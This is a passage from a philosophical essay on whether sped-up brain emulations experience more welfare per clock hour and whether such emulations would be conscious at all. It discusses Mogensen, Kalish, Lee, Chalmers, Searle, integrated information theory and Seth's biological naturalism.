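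Schukraft also argues from intensity. If two people get the same electric shock and it hurts one of them more, what matters is how much it hurts, not the voltage. Schukraft suggests treating duration the same way, so that what matters is how long an experience feels. Mogensen replies that the analogy supports only a distinction between the sensation and its cause. With a hot stove, we care about the intensity of the burning sensation rather than the temperature of the metal, and about how long the sensation lasts rather than how long the hand touched the stove. But a clock can measure how long the sensation lasts. To show that felt duration matters, Schukraft would need a parallel claim that what matters about a pain is how intense it *seems* rather than how intense it is, and Mogensen isn't sure that claim makes sense.

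This seems right to me as far as the analogy goes. It removes one argument for felt duration but does not settle the question.

### Thinking faster than the world moves

People in accidents often say that time slowed down. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. To explain such reports, the philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips propose that we sense how fast outside events go relative to our own thinking. In an emergency, thought speeds up, so we think more during each event and it seems longer. Phillips holds that we notice the thoughts directly, while Arstila holds that we notice how often we can shift attention or start a new action. Mogensen calls the general idea cognitivism.

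Stetson and colleagues (2007) tested a rival explanation, that fear speeds up perception itself. Volunteers jumped from a raised platform and, as they fell, watched a display that alternated slightly too fast for a person at rest to read. If fear sped up their vision, they should have been able to read it. They couldn't, though afterwards they estimated that their own fall had lasted much longer than other people's.

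This result is consistent with cognitivism, because faster thinking needn't sharpen anybody's eyesight. It is also consistent with Stetson and colleagues' conclusion that nothing about the passage of time changed during the fall, and that the volunteers only remembered the fall as long.

Suppose cognitivism is true, and two people have equally intense toothaches for one minute. One of them thinks twice as fast as usual, so her minute seems longer. Mogensen thinks this alone clearly doesn't make her toothache worse. Racing thoughts could make it worse indirectly, for example by fixing her attention on the pain or filling her with dread, but only by making the pain more intense, and the comparison holds intensity fixed.

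Mogensen thinks that if felt duration turns out to be a matter of how fast we think, our concern for felt duration doesn't commit us to caring about the speed of thought. Someone might object that people who learn that pain is a pattern of nerve activity still care about pain. Mogensen replies that we know from experience what pain is like and why it's bad, whereas we understand felt duration only vaguely, which is why we needed a theory of it. If the theory identifies felt duration with something that seems unimportant, we probably mistook it for something important because our understanding was vague.

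The most developed reply to this is Kalish's *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics responding to Mogensen. Kalish suspects that the toothache case misleads us. When we imagine thinking faster, we picture a racing mind, which is an ordinary and rather dull experience. We don't imagine that the part of us that perceives speeds up as well. If it did, the world would appear to move in slow motion.

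Kalish's objection is especially strong for uploads, because raising k speeds up every process in the brain model, including pain processing. Cognitivism was developed for cases in which thought gets ahead of perception. It doesn't even clearly imply that a fast upload's time feels long. If the virtual world runs at the same speed as the upload, the ratio of thought to outside events is the same as before the scan, so the upload's time would seem stretched only while it watched our world.

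Mogensen also worries about cognitivism because "amount of thought" has no natural unit. Comparing a human's amount of thought with a hummingbird's could be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This is a serious problem for comparing species, but a much smaller one for comparing an upload with its biological original, since the upload has the same kinds of thoughts and gets through them k times as fast.

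### Counting the frames of experience

Some psychologists think experience comes in separate frames, like a film, even though it seems continuous. People looking at a spinning disc under steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films, which suggests that the visual system samples the scene at intervals.

Herzog and colleagues (2020) report more precise evidence. They showed people a stream of vertical lines, some of which had a small sideways offset. When two offsets in opposite directions came within 450 milliseconds of each other, they cancelled out and people saw neither. The researchers then presented three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first two cancelled out, but the third did not combine with them, although it came only 160 milliseconds after the second. If the brain averaged continuously over a sliding window, the second and third should have combined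 as well. The researchers conclude that the brain gathers visual information in separate batches of about 450 milliseconds and updates experience at the end of each batch.

Other researchers tie the frames to the brain's alpha rhythm, which cycles 8 to 12 times a second. Mioni and colleagues (2020) used weak electric currents to speed up or slow down people's alpha rhythms, which lengthened or shortened their judgements of how long a stimulus lasted. The experiment measured only these judgements, so it doesn't show that anything felt longer. The two lines of research also may not describe the same frames, since an alpha cycle lasts about a tenth of a second and Herzog's windows are more than four times as long. White (2018) reviewed the evidence for discrete perception and found it unpersuasive.

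Carla Merino-Rajme's theory of felt duration builds on this idea. Each frame, which she calls a quantum, feels like one unit of time, so an event's felt duration is the number of frames it contains. If frames last 450 milliseconds, a minute contains about 133. An upload at k = 1,000 would have about 133,000 in a minute of wall-clock time, so under this theory, unlike cognitivism, it has a thousandfold advantage in felt duration whatever its environment.

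Kalish doubts that felt duration is just frame rate. Suppose a person's frames sped up while the rest of her thinking ran at its usual rate. If her experience ran ahead of her thinking, she would experience a conversation before she had it. More plausibly, she would experience the same conversation in finer detail, just as a film with more frames per second is smoother without being longer. This objection doesn't apply to uploads that run uniformly faster, because their thinking speeds up along with their frames.

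Even if Merino-Rajme is right, it doesn't follow that more frames make a pain worse. They would if each frame were one unit of pain, since a thousand times as many frames would then be a thousand times as much pain. But Mogensen objects that a conscious mind might have no frames. If its experience flowed continuously, there would be no good answer to how many experiences made up a minute of its pain. If we counted one, because the pain never breaks off, eight hours of agony would be no worse for it than one second. Counting none or infinitely many wouldn't give sensible comparisons either. So the number of frames can't be the basic measure of how much pain there is, and anyone who thinks more frames make a pain worse has to explain why dividing it into more of them is bad.

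Mogensen considers two explanations a defender could offer. One is that more frames might let a person feel peaks in pain that a slower mind would blur into an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pain alternates evenly between intensity 8 and intensity 2, and that badness grows with the square of intensity. For someone who feels each peak and trough, the average badness is (64 + 4) ÷ 2 = 34. Someone whose frames blend them feels a steady 5, with a badness of 25. The extra frames therefore make the pain worse if blending works like averaging, which nobody has shown. But a steady pain has no peaks to reveal, so extra frames wouldn't make it worse.

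### A ceiling on how much worse a pain could get

The other explanation supposes that consciousness flickers. The person feels something only during a brief percept in each frame, and is unconscious between percepts without noticing. Mogensen doesn't think the frame experiments support this, since the brain could equally hold each percept until the next one replaces it, as a modern screen holds an image. But if consciousness did flicker, packing percepts more tightly into a painful hour would make the person feel pain for more of that hour, which would plainly be worse.

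The benefit, or harm, has a limit. Suppose each percept lasts x milliseconds and the gap after it lasts y milliseconds.

- In each cycle of x + y milliseconds, the person feels pain for x.
- The share of the hour that contains pain is therefore x ÷ (x + y).
- If the percepts keep their length while the gaps shrink to nothing, the share rises to 1.
- The pain has then grown by a factor of 1 ÷ [x ÷ (x + y)] = (x + y) ÷ x = 1 + y/x.

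Using invented values, closing every gap makes the pain at most 1.25 times as bad if x = 40 and y = 10, and at most five times as bad if x = 10 and y = 40. For a thousandfold increase, y would have to be 999 times x, so a person with one-millisecond percepts would be conscious for only one millisecond in every second of waking life. For a millionfold increase, percepts would have to fill only a millionth of our waking lives.

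For uploads, running faster adds even less than the ceiling suggests, because the formula assumes that percepts keep their length as the gaps between them shrink. Raising k speeds up everything in the brain model, so it should shorten both percepts and gaps, to x/k and y/k. The share of the hour that contains pain then stays at x ÷ (x + y), and the upload's headache is exactly as bad as a human's. Mogensen also doubts the assumption in general, since he knows of no reason to think that percepts keep their length when time slows down.

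Michael St. Jules, commenting on Mogensen's summary, suggested a way around the ceiling. If percepts were instantaneous, no number of them would take up any clock time, so we would have to measure pain by counting them, and twice as many painful percepts would mean twice as much pain. Mogensen called this an interesting objection that he would have to think about more. Kalish, who wants to defend subjective time, thinks instantaneous percepts are unlikely.

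In any case, the flickering story is inconsistent with the view it was meant to defend, because it implies that how bad a pain is still depends on how much clock time it fills.

### Simone's life, replayed

A thought experiment about replays keeps many people convinced that speed matters. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone from birth to death. Engineers then simulate her whole life on a computer several times. Each run goes through the same computations in the same order, but one finishes in under an hour and another takes decades. Suppose each run creates a conscious person. None of these people could tell how fast her life was running, and each has the same first kiss and the same broken leg. It seems natural to say their lives feel equally good. Since the lives differ enormously in clock time, clock time can't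 be the right measure, and subjective time is the obvious alternative.

This argument doesn't depend on cognitivism or frames, so it is the most promising one for Bostrom's version of subjective time. Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that if the lives are equally good in how they feel, subjective time is a plausible explanation, but he denies that we have reason to think they are.

One argument for this view is that the faster and slower lives are indistinguishable from the inside. Vacchablogga argues that two experiences that feel exactly the same are equally good or bad in themselves. Five minutes of pain at one subjective rate feels, by definition, just like ten minutes of pain while time seems to pass twice as fast, so the two must be equally bad.

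Mogensen asks what "indistinguishable" means for experiences that take time. Six minutes of pain can end in the same state of mind as one minute of pain with false memories of five more, but they aren't equally bad. So we need to compare the experiences moment by moment, which requires deciding how to pair the moments. If we pair them by the clock, Simone and her fast copy are easy to tell apart, since ten minutes in, one is a newborn and the other may be at school. If we pair them by subjective time, they match, but only because we have assumed that subjective time is the right way to pair them.

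A defender could say that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is *some* way to pair all their moments so that the moments in each pair feel the same. Mogensen's counterexample is a mind that exists for one second and feels a pain of constant intensity throughout. Its memory spans only the few milliseconds it needs to experience a present at all. If the same mind had the same constant pain for two seconds, we could pair each moment t in the short pain with the moment 2t in the long one (0.3 seconds with 0.6, for example), and every pair would match. By the defender's definition, the two pains are indistinguishable and so equally bad, yet the two-second pain is surely worse.

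The example refutes that definition, but it's less clear that it applies to Simone's case. If the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, its brain goes through twice as much activity in two seconds as in one, whereas Simone's replays all contain the same amount. A defender could therefore allow only pairings that match each stage of brain activity with the same stage in the other run. Simone's lives would then match, while the ordinary one-second and two-second pains would not. If instead the two-second pain is the one-second pain run at half speed, it is a shorter version of Simone's case, and it is no longer obvious that the longer pain is worse. Mogensen could fairly reply that pairing by stages assumes that stages matter more than seconds. But then neither side has a neutral way to pair the moments, and the replay case doesn't settle whether stages or seconds matter more.

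### Two identical brains

The other reason to think Simone's lives are equally good is that they involve the same computation. The Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, specifies which state follows which but not how long each state lasts. If a mind is a computation of this kind, speed shouldn't affect what it is like to be that mind.

Mogensen thinks we can't conclude that duration is unimportant just because the Turing machine model leaves out time. Critics have long objected to this omission because real thinking happens in real time, and defenders of computational theories respond by adding assumptions about how long each operation takes. Experience also unfolds in time, so a model that omits time is presumably incomplete.

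The argument does not depend on computers. Two physically identical brains could go through the same events in the same order, one at double speed. In the fast brain, signals travel twice as fast and the gaps between neuron firings are half as long. If both brains have the same headache, it lasts an hour in the slow one and half an hour in the fast one. It seems doubtful that the slower headache is twice as bad.

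Mogensen's objection still applies to anyone who reasons from a list of events that leaves out their timing. But at matching stages both people think the same thoughts, say the same things and beg for the same painkillers. If clock time is the measure, one of them is twice as badly off because of a difference that neither could notice and that changes nothing either of them does. This result is strange but not contradictory, since a fact about someone's welfare might be hidden from her. I think the two brains are a stronger objection to clock time than the Turing machine was.

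The view has stranger implications for slow uploads. If a pleasant calendar hour is worth the same at any speed, a happy upload gets as much pleasure per calendar year at k = 0.001 as at k = 1, for a small fraction of the computing. The most computationally efficient way to fill the future with happiness would then be to run happy minds as slowly as possible. Yet if the computer stops altogether, the upload is unconscious and gets no pleasure. Bostrom would say that a very slow upload is mostly paused, so its value should shrink smoothly towards zero as it slows.

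Someone who measures experience by clock time could agree that an upload feels nothing between steps and count only the time the computer is active. According to another comment on Mogensen's summary, lowering a processor's clock speed leaves signals moving through the chip about as fast as before and only lengthens the wait between bursts of signals. If the waits contain no experience, a slow run and a fast run on the same chip contain equal amounts of pain, even by the clock. This yields the equality Bostrom wants, but only when the speedup comes from shorter waits. An upload moved to a chip whose signals travel faster would have less active time per step, and so less pain or pleasure per step.

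### Measuring the subject instead of the clock

Kalish tries to explain why the amount of processing should matter. The thesis starts with an arcade game in the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a player lives through another person's whole life in a few minutes. If you took off a headset and learned that your own life so far had been such a game, it would be hard to accept that all your friendships and griefs added up to only a few minutes of good and bad experience.

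But Kalish argues that we shouldn't rely on this reaction, because you would have the same one if the game had lasted a few minutes at ordinary speed and had given you false memories of decades, most of which never happened. To show that the accelerated life is different, a defender has to say what it contains more of.

Kalish answers that welfare is always welfare *for* somebody. On what the thesis calls the container view, a person is like a bucket, and we measure how much pleasure it holds and for how long. On the subject view, we measure how much mental life the person goes through while feeling the pleasure. If E(t) is how good an experience is at clock time t, total welfare is ∫E(t)dt on the container view and ∫E(t)T′(t)dt on the subject view, where T′(t) is how quickly the subject's mental life is unfolding. For an upload running at a steady speed k, T′ is k, so an hour of clock time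 at k = 1,000 counts a thousand times as much as an equally good hour at k = 1.

The formula states the claim but doesn't prove it, because including T′ still needs to be justified. According to Kalish, Mogensen's main worry was that the thesis may focus on the wrong aspect of us. T′ measures the pace of thought, but we might identify at least as much with our feelings, and it's less clear that feelings have a pace independent of clock time.

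Kalish replies by comparing experience with other things in the brain. If a brain runs twice as fast, its neurons fire twice as often and it uses twice as much of a hormone per hour. Nobody would insist that a slow brain uses more hormone because it takes longer to process each molecule, so Kalish asks why we should measure experience in that odd way. The comparison shows that measuring by the clock is a choice, but not that the choice is wrong. A pain might be more like the warmth of a stove, which lasts longer if the stove stays on longer, than like a quantity of fuel. Kalish admits that the answer doesn't feel complete.

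Kalish still sides with subjective time because of a choice that no theory seems able to explain away. Offered one second of agony or half a second of the same agony stretched into a million subjective years, Kalish could not choose the half second. On Mogensen's view, if nothing else about the agony differs, its felt length is no reason to refuse the half second. Most people would share Kalish's horror at that option, and a theory that requires ignoring it needs very strong support.

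### No ruler inside experience

Lee shares the horror, or at least the ordinary preference behind it, but concludes that nothing supports it. He imagines choosing between two hour-long pains of equal intensity. Before one of them, somebody will double the speed of all your neural processing, so that the hour is subjectively like two. By common sense, you should choose the pain without the speedup. Lee thinks this preference would be justified only if experience had an inner measure of its own length, a felt duration that belongs to the pain itself, and he argues that it has none.

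Some of his evidence comes from an illusion in which an unusual item in a series of identical sounds or pictures seems to last longer than the rest. If people judged all durations by a single internal measure, the odd item should make everything they experience at that moment seem longer. But Pariyadath and Eagleman (2007) found that an odd sound doesn't change how fast a light seems to flicker.

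His deeper reason is a theory of how we experience change. Lee thinks that when you hear one note follow another, your brain collects the two notes and presents them together in one short experience, with their order as part of its content. You don't have a long experience with a first part and a second part. On this view, a stretch of conscious life is a series of these short experiences, which he calls atoms. Each atom can present an event as long or short, but the series as a whole has no felt length. His conclusion depends on this theory, which he says he argues for more fully elsewhere.

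He also considers whether the inner measure of duration could be the amount of information in experience per second. He says information might help the brain keep time, as sand helps an hourglass, but a mind could have plenty of information and no sense of duration, so information is at most a cause of felt length. The same objection would apply to measuring duration by the number of thoughts.

If Lee is right, pains are very hard to measure. Two imaginary people, Slowly and Quickly, each have five minutes of steady, equally intense pain, but five minutes feels as long to Slowly as ten minutes does to Quickly. Their pains feel the same at each moment, so nothing in the pains themselves makes Slowly's worse, even though more time seems to pass for her. But each moment t of a steady five-minute pain also feels the same as moment 3t of an equally intense fifteen-minute pain in the same person.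 Lee thinks clock time isn't part of what an experience is like, so he can't find a difference in feeling between those pains either.

Lee's pairing works just like Mogensen's f(t) = 2t, but he draws the opposite conclusion from it. Mogensen is sure that the longer pain is worse, so he infers that two pains can match moment for moment without being equally bad. Lee trusts the matching and infers that our confidence that longer pains are worse has no basis in the pains themselves. His view implies that the upload's steady one-hour headache matches a human headache of one hour, and also one of six weeks. There may be no answer to which of them it really equals.

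Lee allows a pain to have a length only in the limited sense of how long it seems afterwards. He admits that this can't support the usual preferences. A drug that made you remember an operation as brief would hardly make the operation less painful, and a pain can leave you too disoriented to have any sense of how long it lasted. He accepts these consequences and suggests that we may have to revise the preferences. The problem would be worst for hedonists, who need to add up pleasure and pain over time, but nearly every theory of welfare requires some of this adding.

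### What a theory of felt duration would have to show

Mogensen says he knows of no theory that would make felt duration matter to welfare, but he has no argument to rule one out. He doesn't claim to have proved that clock time is the right measure. He concludes that the burden of proof is on those who think speed adds welfare.

Advocates of uploading can still appeal to uncertainty about whether speed adds welfare. Suppose somebody gives a 10 per cent chance to the view that an hour at k = 1,000 counts as 1,000 ordinary hours, and 90 per cent to the view that it counts as one. If she averages the two views by their probability, the hour is worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or about 101 ordinary hours. Philosophers disagree about whether to average over moral theories, but anyone who does would have to be far more confident than Mogensen that speed adds no welfare before she could ignore it.

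To meet his challenge properly, a theory would have to locate felt length in the experience as it happens, not in beliefs about it. It would have to apply to minds in their normal state, when nothing seems fast or slow to them, and give the same answer for minds with frames and minds without. It would also have to explain why, if two pains have the same intensity and clock time, the one with more felt length is worse for the person who has it. To support the thousandfold claim about uploads, it would have to show that felt length grows in proportion to k even when the upload's surroundings speed up too.

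The number of Merino-Rajme's frames grows in proportion to k, but nobody has explained why having more of them is bad. Filling the gaps between percepts would be bad, but a uniform speed-up doesn't fill them. The most promising candidate may be the number of stages of mental activity a person goes through, which Bostrom and Kalish both favour. It rises with k, and the case of the two identical brains makes it attractive. Its defenders still have to show that a pain consists of those stages, so that going through more of them in an hour means having more pain rather than the same hour of pain in a busier brain.

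## The view that a sped-up emulation might feel nothing

Whether an upload's headache amounts to one hour of pain or six weeks matters only if the upload can feel pain. Functionalists think a faithful emulation could, because on their view a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that leads to distress, wincing and a search for relief. Any system whose states play the same roles has the same mental states, whatever it is made of. Computational functionalists add that the roles are computational, so running the right program would be enough.

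The philosopher John Searle, integrated information theorists and biological naturalists all deny that an emulation would be conscious. Most of their reasons don't depend on speed, so if they are right, an emulation would be no more conscious at k = 1 than at k = 1,000. Alternatively, an emulation might be conscious at normal speed, but its experience might change or disappear when it ran faster.

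### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Karnofsky's argument about replacing his neurons is a short version of one that the philosopher David Chalmers developed in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Chalmers defends the principle that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious being has the same kind of experiences. He specifies a functional organisation by listing a system's components, whatever they are made of, along with the states each can be in and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on outside inputs.

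Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon copy of Chalmers with the same organisation feels nothing. Surgeons could turn Chalmers into this copy by replacing his neurons with chips one at a time, as in Karnofsky's version. His experience would have to disappear at some point during the replacement. If it vanished all at once, swapping a single cell back and forth would switch all his experience on and off, and no known law of nature has such abrupt jumps.

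If experience faded instead, there would be someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he sees only tepid pink and feels only a mild twinge. Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that the felt qualities of experience, called qualia, never fade.

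Searle, by contrast, had imagined that the patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that some process in the brain would have to underlie the patient's new thoughts and horror. There is no such process, he argues, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would do in somebody calmly looking at a red object.

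Joe's case doesn't rule out a silicon copy with vivid but different experiences, such as seeing blue where Chalmers sees red. To address this possibility, Chalmers imagines replacing the brain in ten equal stages. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must make a noticeable difference. Surgeons install the silicon circuit for that stage beside the neurons it copies, with a switch between them. Each flip changes how an apple looks, from red to blue or back, "before my eyes", but the person watching it notices nothing because the processing is the same either way.

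Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find this absurd, because introspection could easily miss a real change if the new circuit sends the front of the brain exactly the same signals as the old one. The philosopher Ned Block objects that the replacement argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If experience depends on living tissue, a person's experience does change during the surgery, though they may not experience the change itself. Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved the principle. His argument shows that anyone who denies it must accept either that experience can vanish abruptly or that a rational person paying full attention can be badly wrong about their own experience.

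The argument applies directly only to a replacement that runs at normal speed, because each chip has to respond in time for the living neurons around it. It also doesn't show that such chips are possible. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle would still hold if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the required organisation.

Another difference is that Chalmers's silicon brain has a separate chip for every neuron, while a computer running an emulation may use one processor to update many neurons in turn. Chalmers extends his argument by replacing the neurons with tiny clerks, who keep written records of each neuron's state. The clerks gradually take over one another's jobs until a single clerk does everything. He thinks the system would still be conscious, although the clerk wouldn't have the system's experiences.

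### Storms and calculators

Searle objects that a model need not have the properties of the thing it models. A computer doesn't get wet when it simulates a rainstorm, and it might likewise feel nothing when it simulates everything a conscious brain does. Searle thinks brains produce consciousness through their biological causal powers, so a machine would need equivalent powers to be conscious.

A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculator really does add numbers, as one commenter points out in a discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*. Whether a simulated brain would feel pain depends on whether feeling is more like raining or more like adding. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, agrees that simulating a computation can amount to performing it. But he says that a simulated brain is guaranteed to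 be conscious only if computation is sufficient for consciousness, which is the point in dispute. The rainstorm comparison therefore illustrates Searle's view but gives it little independent support.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, propose a test for whether a simulation has the brain's organisation. Changing a variable in the machine must have effects that correspond to those of changing its counterpart in the brain. The machine's variables must also be working parts of it, rather than labels assigned by an observer. A running emulation might pass this test. A film of a brain fails, because altering one frame doesn't change the next, and so does a table listing the right response to every possible history of inputs, unless its internal workings match the brain's.

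Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, any machine that passes has the same conscious properties as the brain. They admit that the result follows almost immediately from their definitions. It is useful because critics must then say what a simulation lacks, and integrated information theory gives a precise answer.

### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, experience is identical to a certain kind of physical cause-and-effect structure. The theory measures how far a system's parts work as a whole. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) explains that the calculation starts with the probability of each possible next state given each current state. It then finds the division into parts that makes the least difference to how the system constrains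 its own past and future. That difference is the system's integrated information, φ. A set of parts is conscious only if its φ is higher than that of any other set that overlaps with it. Two people on the telephone affect each other, but each brain is far more integrated than the pair, so there are two minds and no third made of both.

A conventional computer would score low because each of its circuit elements connects to only a few others. Tononi and Christof Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), suspect that such a computer would break up into many tiny systems with low φ, each existing at the fast timescale of the computer's clock. Running a detailed simulation of a brain wouldn't change this. They compare this to simulating a star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer.

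Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied IIT to small systems of simple on-off units and to a basic stored-program computer, made of similar units, that simulated them perfectly. By IIT's measures, the computer could differ in experience from a system it simulated, even though the two were functionally equivalent. This held regardless of what the simulated system did. The examples show what IIT implies, but they don't show that IIT is true.

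Under IIT, silicon hardware could be conscious. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense that we are. An upload might therefore be conscious on chips physically connected like neurons but not on an ordinary computer, even though it would say the same things on both.

Functionalists see this as a reason to doubt IIT. Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual neuron replacement to argue against the theory. The problem is clearest in the final stages of Chalmers's thought experiment, when fewer and fewer clerks do all the work. IIT implies that a unified experience breaks up or disappears while the system goes on describing it. Supporters of IIT accept this because they think experience depends on what a system is, and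 that two systems that do the same things can still differ in what they are.

Kanai and Ma question two of IIT's assumptions. The first is that the parts of a computer should be its hardware elements, when combinations of those elements might capture its organisation better. The second is that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail. Without this second assumption, an emulated brain could be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, whether or not the computer was conscious at the level of its transistors. They claim that IIT's conclusion about simulations depends on this assumption, but not that the assumption is false.

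### Consciousness as a property of living things

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not all of them are. He argues in part that what neurons do may be inseparable from what they are made of. He cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine-grained timing all influence neural activity. Replacing living cells with chips would therefore change how the brain works and how the person behaves. If so, Chalmers's story about Joe fails because it assumes that Joe's behaviour would stay the same.

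Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain by diffusing freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signalling is tied to their metabolism.

An advocate of emulation can reply that these are reasons to build a more detailed model. Many of the specialists at the Oxford workshop already expected that models would need to include chemical concentrations. If some other process affects how neurons behave, modellers can try to include that too. If they can't, the emulation will behave differently from its original, and somebody may notice. Chalmers similarly says that his own principle doesn't apply to silicon if silicon can't do what neurons do.

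A more detailed model would still not be alive, however, and Seth has a further argument that life itself matters:

- The brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its errors.
- Some of these predictions concern the inside of the body. They act as targets, such as a safe blood pressure, and the brain works to meet them. Seth thinks emotions, with their good or bad feel, arise from this regulation.
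- The same work of staying alive goes on inside every cell, which constantly rebuilds its own material and maintains its boundary. A computer does nothing of the kind.

Seth concludes that experience probably depends on living matter, though not necessarily on carbon. If he is right, a simulated metabolism would not make an upload alive, and the upload would feel no pleasure or pain at any speed.

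Seth's argument makes it plausible that human feelings evolved to keep bodies alive, but the claim that only living things could have feelings needs more support. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things, and Kanai and Ma ask what living material contributes that another material could not. Seth says his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

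### Whether speed could remove experience

Chalmers mentions speed as a loophole in his argument. Surgeons can't test a much faster circuit by switching it into a normal brain, because the two would be out of sync. They could first speed up the whole brain, but then they would be comparing two fast systems, so speed itself might still change experience. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to change the quality of experience if nothing else about the material could.

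A variant of his story about Joe addresses speed more directly. Suppose an upload in a virtual world is conscious at k = 1, and engineers speed up both the upload and its world by 1 per cent at a time. Reaching k = 1,000 takes about 700 steps. If the upload feels nothing by then, its experience either vanished at one of those small steps or faded while it went on describing vivid colours. Anyone who finds Joe implausible should find this upload implausible too. But even if each stage of its life feels as it did at k = 1, whether subjective time counts for welfare is a separate question.

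IIT seems to offer a reason to think speed matters. *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network* explains that, under the theory, experience has a definite grain in space and time. *The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape* gives IIT's figure for the temporal grain in the human brain as around 200 milliseconds. At k = 1,000, the corresponding events would take 0.2 milliseconds, so one might expect the experience to be lost.

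But 200 milliseconds is an estimate of where integration peaks in human brains, not a minimum for all minds. Marshall and colleagues measure the grain by counting the system's smallest updates, and deliberately avoid describing this as grouping "over time". Their equations use the probabilities of moving from one state to another, not durations. If every part of a brain-like silicon network, including its smallest updates, ran a thousand times faster, φ would stay the same.

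The result could differ if the larger components sped up while the smallest updates kept their old rate. With invented numbers, a simulated neural event that used to span 200,000 small updates would now span 200, and φ might peak at a different grain. To find out, someone would have to calculate φ for the particular hardware. According to IIT, slowing down an emulation on a conventional computer wouldn't make it conscious, because the problem is how the circuits are connected.

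Dynamicists, such as the philosopher Tim van Gelder, object to computational accounts of the mind more generally. They think cognition is a continuous process in which the brain, body and surroundings influence one another in real time. Van Gelder's best-known example is the governor on a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the governor's spinning arms rise and partly close a valve, which slows the engine and lowers the arms again. The governor works because its movements keep time with the engine's, whereas the Turing machine model leaves out timing.

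A functionalist can accept that timing matters and reply that a sped-up emulation preserves relative timing. If the state x of a brain and its surroundings changes according to dx/dt = f(x), speeding everything up by a factor of k gives dx/dt = k × f(x). The system passes through the same states in the same order, and every interval shrinks by the same factor. A digital model only approximates continuous change, but its error depends on how much emulated time each step covers, so running the same steps faster doesn't increase the error. The dynamicist has a better case against connecting a fast upload to a slow robot body, because their relative timing would change.

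Someone could still claim that experience needs a particular physical rate. Seth mentions a theory by Francis Crick and Koch that linked conscious perception to neurons firing in synchrony in the gamma band, around 40 cycles per second. In brain-like hardware at k = 1,000, the rate would be 40,000 cycles per second. The upload's experience would survive if only the synchrony mattered, but would disappear or change if the rate itself were essential.

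A theory of this kind would need to explain what is special about 40 cycles per second. It might also rule out experience in uploads running at k = 1, because an ordinary computer running one need not contain any physical rhythm at 40 cycles per second. The processor works through a long list of numbers, and the rhythm appears only in what the numbers represent. Speeding up an upload would therefore matter mainly if its hardware physically reproduced the brain's rhythms at k = 1.

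### Whether the person scanned survives

Even if the upload is conscious, the person who was scanned gains nothing from its long life unless she is the one living it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be death, while about 28 per cent favoured survival. The survey question didn't distinguish between death because the emulation might feel nothing and death because it might be a conscious copy who is somebody else. Survival is easier to believe in if the brain is replaced gradually, because there is no obvious moment at which the old person ends. Scanning a dead brain has no such continuity, and engineers could run two emulations from one scan. Kanai and Ma think this would produce two instances of the conscious process, and they treat identity as a separate problem.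 If the two emulations are different people with an equal claim to be her, she can't be both.

### What evidence could bear on the question

An accurate emulation would say it is conscious whether or not it is, because it reproduces the processes that make its original say so. If the report is equally likely either way, it isn't evidence that the emulation is conscious. The same problem affects Chalmers's switch. He predicts that the person would report seeing the same red throughout, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously, but Schwitzgebel would expect the same report even if the experience had changed.

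Researchers would learn more from a failure. If patients with silicon implants reported that colours had faded, the chips would be missing something that affects both experience and behaviour, and researchers could look for it. Repeated success at copying behaviour with simple models would count against Godfrey-Smith's claim that non-living parts can't do the same job, though not against Searle or IIT.

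Researchers can also check whether living brains have the scale separation that emulation depends on, and Seth describes new measures that could help. If brains have it at the level of neurons, there is less reason to think an emulation must copy the brain's chemistry. If they don't, simple emulations will probably drift away from human behaviour. Kanai and Ma's test could then show whether a more detailed emulation also responds to internal changes as the brain does. None of this would show that the right organisation is enough for experience.

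Theories of consciousness can be tested more directly in people, because researchers already trust people's reports. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* set out experiments that supporters of IIT and a rival theory agreed on in advance. According to the rival theory, consciousness arises when the brain makes information widely available to its different systems, which a computer could in principle do too. The results, published in 2025, supported some predictions of each theory and contradicted others. Even if experiments on human brains clearly favored IIT, its claim about computers would still be an extrapolation, though a better-supported one.

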